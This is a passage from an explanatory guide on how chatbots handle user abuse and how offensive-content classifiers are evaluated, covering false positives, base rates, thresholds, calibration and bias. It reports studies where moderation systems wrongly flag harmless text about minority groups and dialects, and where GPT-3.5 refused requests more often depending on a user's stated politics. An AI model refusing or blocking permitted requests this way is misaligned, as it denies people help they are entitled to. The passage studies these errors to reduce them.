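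Other studies asked people what they thought of the responses. Xu and colleagues summarise experiments from 2019 and 2020 by Hyojin Chin and others, who compared evasive, sympathetic and counter-attacking bots (one counter-attack was "Did you forget to take your medication today?"). People enjoyed the sympathetic bots more and responded less negatively to them. But the researchers had told participants to be abusive, so the experiments didn't test the bots on people who were really angry. Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019), in *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, asked crowdworkers to rate replies from existing systems. Polite refusal was consistently rated well, while ratings of some other responses depended on the rater's age and the severity of the abuse.

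Changing the subject may stop abuse without showing that anything was wrong with it. *Anticipating Safety Issues* warns that a response can reduce repeat offences and still seem to condone the first one. Li and colleagues raise the same concern about their own recommendation, since Alexa has a female voice by default and users may learn that sexual remarks to women have no consequences. Their results suggest that a bot can object to the remark and still change the subject, because an objection followed by a new topic did almost exactly as well as a polite refusal followed by a new topic (47.1% and 46.6%).

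### Testing the whole system

A good F1 for the classifier doesn't guarantee acceptable conversations, so Xu and colleagues also had people judge the complete system's replies. They took 180 conversations in which crowdworkers had provoked bots, 30 from each of six systems, and had every system they tested reply to each one. Three people rated each reply. Raters who found a reply unacceptable also guessed how many people would agree, on the same scale used for the training data.

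They also recorded how often each system changed the subject when people chatted with it normally:

| System | Acceptable replies | Unacceptable to most people | Non sequiturs in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot with no classifier | 55.0% | 12.2% | – |
| With a 2019 classifier from Dinan and colleagues | 78.2% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| With a newer classifier | 87.2% | 3.3% | 2.6% |
| With a classifier also trained on provoked bots | 94.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
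| With that classifier and a sensitive-topic classifier | 96.6% | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| With safe behaviour trained into the bot | 75.6% | 7.8% | 0.0% |

The classifier trained on conversations with provoked bots caught the most provocations and interrupted ordinary conversations least. If interruptions occur independently, a user who receives ten replies has about a 39% chance of seeing at least one non sequitur with the 2019 classifier, 23% with the newer one and 3% with the one trained on those conversations.

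The comparison between 87.2% and 94.4% is slightly unfair, though. Thirty of the contexts came from workers' attacks on a system that used the newer classifier, and none came from attacks on the best system. A determined user who could practise against the best system would probably get more offensive language past it.

An "acceptable" reply also isn't necessarily helpful, since a bot that changed the subject every time would do extremely well on this test. Even the best system missed cases where the bot went along with a provocation. For example, when asked whether it had a least favourite country, the bot replied that it lived in the United States and hated it there, and the classifier didn't flag the reply.

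Xu and colleagues tested whether the safer systems were still pleasant to talk to. They showed people pairs of conversations, one with BlenderBot alone and one with a safer version, and asked which speaker they would prefer for a long conversation. People chose the system with the 2019 classifier in 55% of comparisons, the newer one in 45% and the best one in 47%. None of these results differed significantly from an even split.

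The test may have been too small to detect a modest loss, since it found no significant loss even for the system that changed the subject in 4.9% of its replies. A system that used only the topic classifier changed the subject in 8.0% of replies and did lose significantly, winning only 37% of comparisons. People evidently tolerated a few strange changes of subject, but not a bot that kept avoiding politics, religion and medicine.

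### Training safe behaviour into the bot

Running a separate classifier takes extra computation, and anyone who downloads an open model can remove the classifier. Xu and colleagues therefore tried to teach BlenderBot to change the subject by itself. They ran a classifier over the bot's training conversations and, wherever it flagged the last message or the reply, replaced the reply with a non sequitur. They then continued training the bot in the usual way, with a setting that controlled how often the altered examples appeared.

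This raised the share of acceptable replies from 55.0% to 75.6%, but running the same classifier alongside the bot gave 87.2%. The trained bot had to recognise an offensive message and respond to it in a single step, while the two-stage system could also catch a bad reply after the bot had written it. Training a new bot from scratch with non sequiturs gave only 68.3%, even though that bot changed the subject in response to 97.2% of Reddit conversations in an automatic test.

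The type of safe reply also mattered. A version of BlenderBot that had learned the canned apology won 40% of comparisons with the original, significantly less than half. The version that had learned non sequiturs, which at least give the person something to talk about, won 46%, which was not significantly different from half.

Developers can combine both methods, so that the bot handles most provocations itself and the classifier catches the rest. A bot that responds sensibly to abuse also lets developers set a higher threshold for flagging the human's messages, so false positives disrupt fewer conversations.

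### What current assistants do when users abuse them

Commercial systems now combine outside checks, such as Microsoft's filters, with behaviour that developers train into the model. Some models can also end a conversation, as Anthropic described in its 2025 research note *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations*.

In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in July 2026. Each conversation began with a harmless request, such as help with code or writing. Over five messages, the user became frustrated, then insulting and finally persistently abusive, while the task stayed the same. The researchers ran 48 conversations with each model, half in English and half in Chinese. Three other language models labelled the replies.

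The table shows what the models did after the fifth message. A reply can count in more than one column.

| Model | Ended the exchange with no way back | Stepped back but could resume | Still did some of the work | Objected to the user's tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.2% | 22.9% | 25.0% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3 Max | 27.1% | 35.4% | 33.3% | 37.5% |
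| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.8% | 25.0% | 22.9% | 14.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 87.5% | 14.6% | 97.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0% | 64.6% | 16.7% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 6.2% | 79.2% | 75.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.0% | 29.2% | 91.7% | 75.0% |

The models responded to insults differently. Gemini often closed with a line such as "Understood. I will leave the conversation here", without mentioning the insults. Claude Fable 5 nearly always objected to them and always offered further help, but seldom did any of the task in the same reply. Grok 4.5 usually objected but still did some of the task, which may be best for a customer who is rude because something is broken.

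No model ended the conversation in the first three turns, and only four of 384 replies did so in the fourth. Guey and colleagues used two of their tasks with both abusive users and users who were frustrated but made no personal insults. On those tasks, models ended 11 of 96 abusive conversations and 1 of 64 frustrated ones. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups of users also differed in other ways.

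The labels for ending an exchange matched human labels fairly well (F1 of 0.84), but the labels for stepping back were less reliable (0.64 to 0.68). The researchers recorded only the models' text, so a model that wrote that it was leaving may not have ended the conversation. They also used the models through a developer interface without adding their own instructions, so a company's finished chatbot could behave quite differently.

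### Keeping flagged messages out of later training

Conversations with users are useful for improving a chatbot, but they also contain users' abuse. Jabberwacky, for example, stored what people wrote and reused it in later conversations, so its operators had to filter out most of the obscenities and abuse to keep its replies acceptable.

Xu and colleagues compared two ways to clean training data, using Reddit conversations and smaller versions of their bot. One removed an example if the classifier flagged either the reply or the conversation before it, which kept 70% of the data. The other removed everything by any author who had more than 12% of their posts flagged, which kept only 30%.

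An automatic classifier flagged 15.9% of the bot's replies to Reddit conversations when the bot was trained on unfiltered data. Removing the worst authors from the training set reduced this to 11.1%, while removing individual offensive examples reduced it to 5.8% and kept more than twice as much data. Much of the offensive language evidently came from people who were usually civil, so removing the worst authors leaves much of it in the training set.

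The same filters can work on a chatbot's logs. Developers should remove a flagged human message from the training data if the bot is learning to write it, but they can keep it if the bot is learning to answer it, provided the answer is good and doesn't agree with the abuse.

If developers train a bot on logs that contain many of the system's non sequitur replacement replies, they accidentally repeat Xu and colleagues' method, and the bot also learns the classifier's false positives. It might, for example, change the subject whenever someone mentions a cruel boss. Developers should therefore mark every replacement reply in the logs and leave it out of the training data unless a person has confirmed the flag.

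Messages the classifier missed are harder to remove because nothing in the logs marks them. Running a newer classifier over old logs before each round of training would catch some of them. The flagged messages are still worth keeping in a separate, restricted collection if privacy rules allow it, since people can label them and use both the correct and mistaken flags to train the next classifier.

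## Measuring false positives and false negatives

Before developers decide how to act on flags, they need to know how many flags are wrong and how many offensive messages the classifier misses. Precision in a published test is a poor guide to precision in a live chatbot, because it depends on how common offensive messages were in the test. Recall and the false positive rate, which is the share of acceptable messages that the classifier flags, are usually better guides. In the invented batch of 1,000 messages used earlier to define precision and recall, the false positive rate was 20 ÷ 950, or 2.1%.

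Developers should measure false positive and false negative rates separately for the human's messages and the chatbot's replies. When *GLiGuard* compared seven guard models, PolyGuard-Qwen had the best average F1 on users' prompts (89.4) but the second-worst on replies (69.3). F1 here is averaged over the safe and unsafe classes. A combined score would not show this gap. Base rates also differ between the two sides. When Xu and colleagues had people provoke bots, roughly half of the humans' messages were offensive, but only about a quarter of the bots' were.

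### How the base rate changes precision

Let b be the base rate, R the recall and F the false positive rate. Offensive messages that the classifier flags make up bR of all messages, and acceptable ones that it flags make up (1 − b)F. Precision is therefore:

precision = bR ÷ (bR + (1 − b)F)

Dinan and colleagues published precision and recall for their 2019 classifiers on Wikipedia comments, before adversarial training and after three rounds of it. About 10% of the test comments were offensive (the printed shares don't quite add up to 100%). With b, R and precision known, the formula gives F, and F then gives the precision at other base rates:

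| | Before | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Precision on the test set | 85.29% | 71.35% |
| Recall | 81.53% | 86.07% |
| Implied false positive rate | 1.6% | 3.8% |
| Precision if 5% of messages are offensive | 73% | 54% |
| Precision if 1% are offensive | 35% | 18% |
| Precision if 0.1% are offensive | 5% | 2% |

If 1% of messages were offensive, most flags from either classifier would be wrong. Out of 100,000 messages, the original classifier would catch 815 of the 1,000 offensive ones and wrongly flag about 1,550 acceptable ones. The retrained classifier would catch 861 and wrongly flag about 3,800, or roughly 50 more false positives for each additional offensive message caught.

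The comparison is slightly unfair to adversarial training because Dinan and colleagues chose the retrained classifier's threshold to get the best F1 on adversarial messages, not on Wikipedia comments. A higher threshold would have removed some of the false positives but also lowered recall.

The formula also assumes that R and F stay the same when the base rate changes, but they may not. In the test set that Xu and colleagues built from provoked bots, 944 of 2,598 messages (36%) were offensive, and their best classifier had an F1 of 80.8. If its precision and recall were both 80.8%, it flagged about 11% of the acceptable messages, and at a base rate of 1% its precision would be 7%. But in ordinary chat, the same classifier triggered a change of subject in only 0.3% of replies, so its false positive rate there must have been far below 11%. The acceptable messages in the test set came from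 hostile conversations, so developers should measure F on the kind of harmless conversation their users have.

Results on real prompts show how much false positives can lower precision. Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Bielik Guard*, compared small Polish guard models that cover hate, vulgar language and three other kinds of harm. Their model, Bielik Guard, had a precision of 77.65% and a false positive rate of 0.63%, against 31.55% and 4.70% for a rival of the same size. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, report that the set contained 3,000 prompts. At that size, the percentages fit 66 correct flags and 19 wrong ones for Bielik Guard, and 65 correct and 141 wrong ones for the rival. The two models apparently caught almost the same number of harmful prompts, so nearly all of the difference in precision came from false positives.

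### Errors per conversation

A small false positive rate adds up over a conversation. With the original 2019 classifier, the chance that 12 harmless turns all pass is 0.984^12, or about 82%, so the chance of at least one false positive is about 18%. With the retrained classifier, that chance is about 37%. If the human's and the bot's messages have different false positive rates, the calculation uses a separate term for each. With six turns each, a rate of 2% for the human's messages and 0.5% for the bot's gives 1 − 0.98^6 × 0.995^6, or 14%.

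These calculations assume that errors are independent, which is doubtful. Someone discussing a war game will write "kill" repeatedly, and a classifier that wrongly flags one of those messages will probably flag others. If the classifier also takes earlier turns as input, the word can affect how it labels later messages. False positives therefore tend to cluster in a few conversations.

At the original classifier's rate, 100 conversations of 12 harmless turns contain about 19 false positives. The share of conversations affected depends on how those errors are distributed. It would be about 17% if they were independent, and only about 6% if each affected conversation had three, but those users would have a much worse experience. The share could be as low as 1.6%, if every turn in the affected conversations were flagged, or as high as 19%, if no conversation had more than one false positive.

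Developers should run the classifier on complete harmless conversations and count how many contain at least one false positive. They should also check whether the same users are affected repeatedly, since the average rate can be low even when a few people can hardly use the chatbot.

### Estimating what the classifier missed

People can estimate a classifier's precision by labeling a sample of flagged messages. They must also label a random sample of unflagged messages to estimate how many offensive messages it misses.

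Suppose users send a chatbot a million messages in a month and the classifier flags 12,000. Labellers check 500 random flagged messages and find 300 offensive, so about 7,200 of the flagged messages are offensive. They then check 5,000 random messages from the 988,000 unflagged ones and find 10 offensive. The estimates follow:

- Misses: 988,000 × 10 ÷ 5,000, or about 1,980.
- Recall: 7,200 ÷ (7,200 + 1,980), or 78%.
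- Base rate: 9,180 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.9%.
- False positive rate: 4,800 ÷ 990,820, or 0.5%.

The estimate of misses is based on only ten messages. A count of ten has a 95% interval of about 4.8 to 18.4, so the classifier could plausibly have missed anywhere from 950 to 3,630 offensive messages, which would put recall between 66% and 88%. This recall range doesn't account for the uncertainty in the 7,200. Each of the ten messages represents almost 200, so if a labeller changes their mind about one, the estimate of misses changes by almost 200.

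Labelling 20,000 unflagged messages and finding 40 offensive ones would narrow the range for recall to about 73% to 84%. If a sample of 5,000 contained none, the classifier could still have missed up to about 590 across all the unflagged messages. As a rule of thumb, when a sample contains no offensive messages, the upper limit on their share of all unflagged messages is 3 divided by the sample size.

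Developers can save effort by sampling more heavily from messages that scored just below the threshold, where misses are more common, and weighting the results to match real traffic. They still need a good sample of low-scoring messages to find insults the classifier doesn't recognise at all. For chatbot messages, they should sample the replies users saw and also save the rejected drafts, or they will have no flagged replies to check.

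Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026), in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, used a language model to label 124,757 discussions among programmers. A second model picked out 1,874 doubtful cases for people to review. To look for missed toxicity, the researchers then checked 4,800 of the remaining discussions that the language model had labelled non-toxic. Four were toxic (0.083%, with a 95% interval of 0.023% to 0.213%).

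The 0.083% that the paper calls a false negative rate is the share of these supposedly non-toxic discussions that were toxic. A false negative rate is normally the share of toxic discussions that the system missed. In this group of about 122,000 discussions, 0.083% is about 100 misses, compared with 946 toxic discussions in the final dataset. The system therefore missed about 10% of toxic discussions, though given the interval, the share could be anywhere from 3% to 22%.

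Measuring error rates requires examples with known or independently judged labels, so monitoring how often the classifier flags messages can't replace this work. A sudden rise in flags might mean that the classifier has got worse, or that a group of trolls has started using the chatbot. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a safety system for AI agents, recommends using block rates, and disagreements between the active policy and one on trial, to find cases worth investigating, but neither is an error rate.

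### Tests that favour the classifier

Judging a filtered chatbot with its own filter makes the chatbot look better than it is. In the earlier example of 100 drafts, four offensive ones got past the filter and reached the user. If the developers run the same filter over the final replies, it will flag none of them, because it has already classified those four as acceptable. The developers need human labels, or at least a classifier with different training data.

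Rahman and colleagues compared the automatic part of their system with ToxiShield, a detector built for programmers' discussions. On 5,000 discussions, their system had an F1 of 0.972 and ToxiShield had 0.148. This test exaggerates the gap because it included only discussions that their second model had not marked as doubtful, and because the labellers judged whether the system's original label was right. Even so, ToxiShield did flag many harmless complaints.

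Adversarial test sets have the opposite bias. A test set collected to defeat one classifier, like the 2019 messages on which the original classifier scored zero by design, isn't a fair way to compare that classifier with one nobody has attacked.

Results also look too good when the test resembles the training data. Górski and colleagues found that 899 of the 900 items in PL-Guard, a public Polish benchmark, were in their training set, so they excluded it from their results. On four other public benchmarks, their classifier and Bielik Guard each did better on two, so a developer who saw only one of these tests could easily have picked the wrong model.

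Lee and colleagues tested four detectors on six older public datasets of hateful and abusive comments. The average share the detectors caught ranged from 63% to 94% across the datasets. When the researchers generated new comments using the categories of abuse from the dataset with the lowest average, the share caught fell to 31%. The detectors may have seen some of the old comments in training, but the new comments may also be subtler, so the drop alone doesn't measure contamination.

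Some tests are so imbalanced that a useless classifier scores well. In Gadzi Język, a benchmark of 520 harmful Polish prompts, 97% of the prompts are about crime. Górski and colleagues calculated that a classifier that labels every prompt only as "crime" would have an F1 of 0.910 on their test portion, when all categories are pooled. A high overall score is almost no evidence that a classifier can detect vulgar language, because the full benchmark has only four examples of it, and missing one lowers recall for that category by 25 percentage points.

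### Wrong labels and small tests

Some apparent errors are mistakes in the reference labels. GLiGuard's developers examined a selection of their model's errors on five benchmarks and found that many of the labels were debatable. For example, the prompt "I need a hit man. Can you find me one?" was labelled "safe", while a question about how to "wipe out the competition" and the remark "Yes, that is the one" were labelled "unsafe". The remark came from a longer conversation, which the benchmark had left out while keeping the label.

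The developers concluded that their model's true error rates are probably lower than the measured rates. They may be right, but they give no count of the wrong labels, and they looked only at cases where the model and the label disagreed. Correcting those labels can only improve the score. The model and the label may both be wrong where they agree, and this method cannot detect those errors. A fair check would have people relabel a random sample of all messages without seeing the old label or the model's prediction.

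Wrong labels distort measured recall most when offensive messages are rare. If 10 of 1,000 messages are offensive, and labellers mark all 10 correctly but also mark 1% of the acceptable messages as offensive, the test set will have about 20 messages labelled offensive, half of them wrongly. A perfect classifier would flag only the 10 that are offensive, so its measured recall would be about 50%.

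Using language models as labellers can make this problem worse. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compared labels from six language models with human labels on 60,668 online comments. The researchers set each model's threshold so that it marked about the same share of comments as toxic as people had (7.5%), but the models marked only 30% to 38% of the comments that people had called toxic. If the best model's labels were the reference, a classifier that matched the human labels exactly would have a precision and recall of about 38%. Neither set of labels is necessarily correct, but a developer can't substitute one for the other.

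Benchmarks may also label something other than what a developer wants to measure. *CourtGuard* (2026) examined disputed cases in ToxicChat, the collection of messages to a public chatbot, and attributed them mainly to real-world noise and to differences in what the labels were meant to capture. For example, someone might try to trick a chatbot into being offensive and get a polite refusal. If the user's message breaks the rule but the reply doesn't, a single label for the exchange will be wrong for one of them.

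Even with perfect labels, small tests give imprecise results. In the 2020 test by Xu and colleagues, people found 170 of 180 replies acceptable when the system used the best offensive-language classifier. That is 94.4%, with a 95% interval from about 90% to 97%. Adding a topic classifier raised the count to 174. Both systems answered the same 180 contexts, so the comparison depends only on the contexts where their results differed. Even if there were just four of these, all in favour of the second system, chance alone would make all four favour the same system one time in eight.

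### Setting the threshold

Many developers start with a threshold of 0.5 because it is the default, but the number has no fixed meaning across systems. GLiGuard uses 0.5 for every category and benchmark, while Lee and colleagues used 0.2 to catch subtler abuse. It is safer to choose an acceptable false positive rate and find the threshold that produces it:

1. Collect random harmless messages from real conversations, with the human's and the bot's in separate sets.
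2. Decide how many harmless conversations the classifier may interrupt. If the limit is 5% of 12-turn conversations and errors are independent, each message can have a false positive rate of about 0.43%.
3. Score the messages and set the threshold so that only this share scores above it.
4. Measure recall at that threshold on offensive messages, then check both rates on messages that played no part in choosing it.

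Checking whether a classifier meets a strict limit on false positives requires many harmless messages. If 10 of 1,000 harmless messages score above the threshold, the measured false positive rate is 1%, but the true rate could easily be 0.5% or 1.8%.

The sample must also contain harmless messages. Górski and colleagues found that their classifier flagged every safe input as crime when its thresholds were fitted on Gadzi Język, which has almost no safe text. Adding safe messages fixed this but lowered recall on adversarial prompts. Their model also appeared to beat Bielik Guard in F1 averaged over the categories, but the lead disappeared when they tuned the thresholds of both models instead of only their own.

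The first version of Bielik Guard flagged too many prompts as crime, so its developers adjusted the threshold for that category. On real prompts, precision rose from 67.27% to 77.65%. These percentages are consistent with a change from 74 correct and 36 wrong flags to 66 correct and 19 wrong, which would mean the adjustment removed 17 false positives but also lost 8 correct flags. On Gadzi Język, where nearly everything is about crime, recall fell from 70.2% to 55.7%.

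Developers shouldn't copy a threshold from one model to another. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six models for deciding when an assistant should offer a hint, a different task that also requires choosing a threshold. The threshold that gave a 2% false alarm rate varied more than threefold between models. In the worst case, using another model's threshold lowered F1 by 28 points.

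An update to the same model can cause similar problems. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies small classifiers that take a larger model's internal state as input and keep their old threshold when the larger model changes. It counts a classifier as damaged if its false positive rate at least doubles or falls to half or less. A halving can mean that the classifier has become less sensitive and produces more false negatives. Developers could check recall after each update and use the same limits to flag changes in the false positive rate.

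Developers sometimes have no useful threshold to choose. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of one reasoning guard's scores were 0 or 1. Some commercial services don't return scores at all. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark of 19 guard models, therefore compared verdicts and reported recall, false positive rate and F1. Developers who use such a service can still measure its errors, but they can only choose among the settings the vendor offers.

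### Whether the scores mean what they seem to

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often messages with those scores are offensive, so about 80% of messages scored near 0.8 should be offensive. A classifier can rank messages perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for example if every offensive message scores 0.4 and every acceptable one 0.3.

Calibration matters when developers use the score as a probability. Suppose they consider missing an offensive message four times as bad as flagging an inoffensive one. They should then flag any message with at least a 20% chance of being offensive, because at 20% the expected harm from not flagging equals the expected harm from flagging (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). A threshold of 0.2 does this only if 20% of the messages that score 0.2 are offensive. Systems that send uncertain cases to a larger model or a person also depend on calibration.

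The usual measure is expected calibration error, which *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) applies to verdicts on both prompts and responses. Researchers sort verdicts into bins by the model's confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps in proportion to the bins' sizes:

expected calibration error = sum over bins of (messages in bin ÷ all messages) × |accuracy − confidence|

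Suppose a guard classifies 900 messages with an average confidence of 98% and gets 97% of them right. It classifies another 100, more difficult messages with an average confidence of 90% and gets only 60% right. The calibration error is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9 percentage points. This average is small even though the guard is overconfident by 30 points on the difficult messages, so developers should also check the error in each bin.

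Recent guard models are reasonably well calibrated on familiar text but poorly calibrated on unfamiliar formats. Pham and colleagues measured calibration errors of 2 to 9 points for the smallest Qwen3Guard on eight sets of ordinary prompts and replies, including 6.3 on ToxicChat. On three unfamiliar formats, the same model's error was 40 to 49 points. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average calibration error of 8.75 points for its own LLaDA-Guard, the lowest in its comparison. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best classifiers in that comparison, but their confidence was less reliable than LLaDA-Guard's. Qwen3Guard also made a larger share of its mistakes with over 90% confidence, which a system that reviews only uncertain cases would miss.

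Asking a language model to rate its confidence may not help either. Rahman and colleagues had a model do this on a scale from 0 to 10, and even the best cut-off identified only 14% of its wrong labels. A small model that used other features, such as whether the discussion was becoming more tense, identified 69%.

The simplest fix is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. In the earlier encoder example, outputs of −0.7 and 0.9 gave a score of 0.83. Dividing both by 2 gives 0.69. Developers choose the constant that best fits a set of labelled messages. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, temperature scaling reduced the error of a guard for images and text from 4.3% to 1.5%. Pham and colleagues found it less effective on unfamiliar formats, where the average error was 18.5 points, compared with 7.9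 when they trained the model to be calibrated.

With two classes, a single temperature doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't help a classifier catch more offensive messages at the same false positive rate. Calibration also depends on the base rate. If a classifier is calibrated on a test set in which half the messages are offensive, messages that score 0.9 include nine offensive ones for every acceptable one. In traffic where 1% of messages are offensive, acceptable messages are 99 times as common as offensive ones, so the odds become 9 to 99 and the same score means a probability of about 8%.

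### What an evaluation should publish

An evaluation should give at least these figures, separately for the human's messages and the chatbot's replies:

- The number of offensive and acceptable messages in the test, where they came from, and how many also appear in the training data.
- The threshold and the data used to choose it.
- Recall and the false positive rate at that threshold, with the raw counts and 95% intervals, and recall at one or two stricter false positive rates if the system provides scores.
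- Precision at the base rate expected in use, with that base rate stated.
- The estimated number of misses in live traffic, with the size of the unflagged sample and the number of offensive messages in it.
- The number of people who labelled each message, how often they agreed, and the results of a blind check of some labels.
- Calibration error on the format the chatbot uses, with the results for each bin, if anyone will treat the scores as probabilities.

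An evaluation of the whole system should also report the share of harmless conversations with at least one false positive, and the length of those conversations.

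## Which messages are wrongly flagged and which are missed

An overall error rate doesn't show whose messages are misclassified. A classifier that wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages may flag 20% of those that mention being gay and 1% of the rest.

Many messages are wrongly flagged or missed because a classifier learns which features go with the label "offensive" in its training examples, whether or not they make a message offensive. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) report on neutral words for minority groups, such as "gay" and "Muslim", in HateXplain, a public collection of labelled posts. Of the sentences containing such a word, 85% were labelled "hate speech". A classifier trained on those posts would learn to treat "Muslim" as strong evidence of hate. It might flag "My Muslim neighbours invited us to dinner" and miss an attack that contains none of the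 words it associates with hate.

The same researchers tested five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024, using more than five million queries. Half the messages in each test set were hateful. The table gives results for HateXplain and ToxiGen. HateXplain's posts are short and blunt. ToxiGen is partly machine-written, and its hateful sentences mostly avoid slurs and swearing.

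| Service | HateXplain: harmless flagged | HateXplain: hateful missed | ToxiGen: harmless flagged | ToxiGen: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 44.2% | 20.0% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 76.8% | 4.0% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 41.1% | 8.9% | 5.6% | about 54% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 61.2% | 10.3% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| Perspective | 42.3% | 20.6% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

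The paper reports a 33.2% miss rate for OpenAI on ToxiGen, but its accuracy figure for the same test implies about 54%. All five services wrongly flagged more of the blunt posts and missed more of the politely worded hate. These figures are out of date, since at least OpenAI has released a new moderation model, in September 2024.

### Tests that change one feature at a time

In an ordinary test set, messages differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell what caused an error. HateCheck, which Paul Röttger and others published in 2021, uses short messages that each test one ability. A developer can write similar ones:

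- "I hate Muslims." (hateful)
- "I don't hate Muslims." (the same words with a negation)
- "Anyone who says 'I hate Muslims' should be ashamed." (the same words, quoted and condemned)
- "I hate mosquitoes." (the same verb with a harmless target)

If a classifier flags the first three but not the fourth, it is reacting to "hate" next to a group's name and ignoring the rest of the sentence. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective had fewer such problems on HateCheck than the research models tested alongside it, but it still had trouble with negation, reclaimed slurs and counter-speech (speech that challenges hatred).

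Hartmann and colleagues also swapped words for minority groups with words for the corresponding majority and compared the scores. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.5, this increase is enough to flag a harmless sentence that would otherwise score 0.3.

Finally, two of the researchers read 928 false positives and sorted them by apparent cause. The examples in this table are invented:

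| Apparent cause | Example | Share of each service's false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral description | "Many Jews fled to Britain in the 1930s." | 9–35% |
| A group's name alone | "My gay uncle is a baker." | 6–27% |
| A slur in a message that isn't hateful | A question about what the slur means | 5–23% |
| Reclaimed slur | A lesbian using a once hostile word for herself | 0–10% |
| Counter-speech | "Stop telling immigrants to go home." | 6–9% |
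| Dialect | "He be working late." | 1–7% |
| Profanity | "That gig was bloody brilliant." | 2–6% |

These are shares of errors, so they depend on what the test sets contain. Dialect may cause few errors simply because few messages were in dialect. Sorting the errors also took judgement. The two readers agreed moderately well (a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and they thought between 2% and 13% of the supposed false positives were hateful after all.

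### Names of groups

Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues measured how often five moderation systems wrongly flagged text about nine groups (*Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, 2024). They tested the systems on about 544,000 short texts, mostly online comments, and about 24,000 items closer to what people write with chatbots, including material about films and television. For each group, they divided the false positive rate by the rate for the whole dataset, so a ratio of 2 means that text about the group was wrongly flagged at twice the overall rate.

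On the short texts, OpenAI's worst ratio was 2.19, for text about non-Christian religions, and Llama Guard's was 2.33, for text about white people. The problem therefore extends beyond minorities, since hateful comments often mention white people too. On the longer items, OpenAI's worst ratio was 5.05, for text about men, although its usual false positive rate there was only about 3%. Violence on television caused many of the false flags on these items, which may explain the result for men.

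The researchers also estimated each group's effect while controlling for the other groups and text length. A connection to a non-Christian religion multiplied the odds of a false flag by about 3 for OpenAI, 4 for Anthropic's Claude with a moderation prompt, and 5 for Llama Guard. Systems tended to flag harmless text in ways that followed stereotypes, marking text about disability as self-harm, text about gay people as sexual, and text about non-Christian religions as hate. Someone auditing only the hate category would miss many of these errors.

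The obvious remedy is to add harmless training examples that mention each group until the group's name no longer predicts the label. Indirect evidence suggests that this kind of work helps. Perspective's developers had worked on the problem for years, and its worst ratio on the short texts was 1.58, the second-lowest of the five systems after Google's 1.20. But this is not a controlled test of the remedy, because the systems differ in many other ways, and Perspective and Google returned scores instead of verdicts.

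A classifier that reads earlier turns may also react to what users have said about themselves. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) gave GPT-3.5 invented user introductions before politically sensitive requests. The model refused conservative requests 76% of the time after a liberal introduction and 44% after a conservative one. These refusals came from an old chatbot, but a developer can test a classifier the same way, by putting different introductions before one harmless message and checking whether the score changes.

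### African American English

The early evidence of dialect bias comes from Twitter. As *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts, Sap and others found in 2019 that features of African American English were correlated with toxicity labels in widely used datasets. Classifiers trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect offensive. A second team found the same kind of bias in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

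Part of the problem came from the labellers. They were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them it was probably in African American English. This remedy has been tested on the labels, but the result doesn't show how much a classifier trained on the new labels would improve. Recruiting labellers who speak the dialect also makes sense, because in a 2022 study people with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate text in that dialect as toxic.

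More recent work suggests that newer models have the same difficulty. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American English makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training collections. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training, agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on text in this dialect than on equivalent text in mainstream white English.

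Neither figure is a false positive rate for a guard model. Developers can measure one by having speakers of the dialect rewrite harmless messages and comparing the scores for the two versions. They shouldn't leave the rewriting entirely to a language model, which may caricature the dialect.

### Slurs, quotation and counter-speech

Someone who reports an insult uses the same words as the person who said it. If a slur appears mostly in attacks in the training data, the classifier will tend to also flag a victim's complaint, a linguist's question or a friend's joke that contains it.

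The evidence on slurs is mixed. Hartmann and colleagues found many false positives containing slurs, but Proebsting and colleagues found that a slur or slang term for a group roughly halved the odds of a false flag from Llama Guard and Claude, after controlling for which group the text was about. The two results may not conflict, because Proebsting and colleagues' list combined slurs with milder slang. Developers should test their own classifier before assuming that every slur triggers a false flag.

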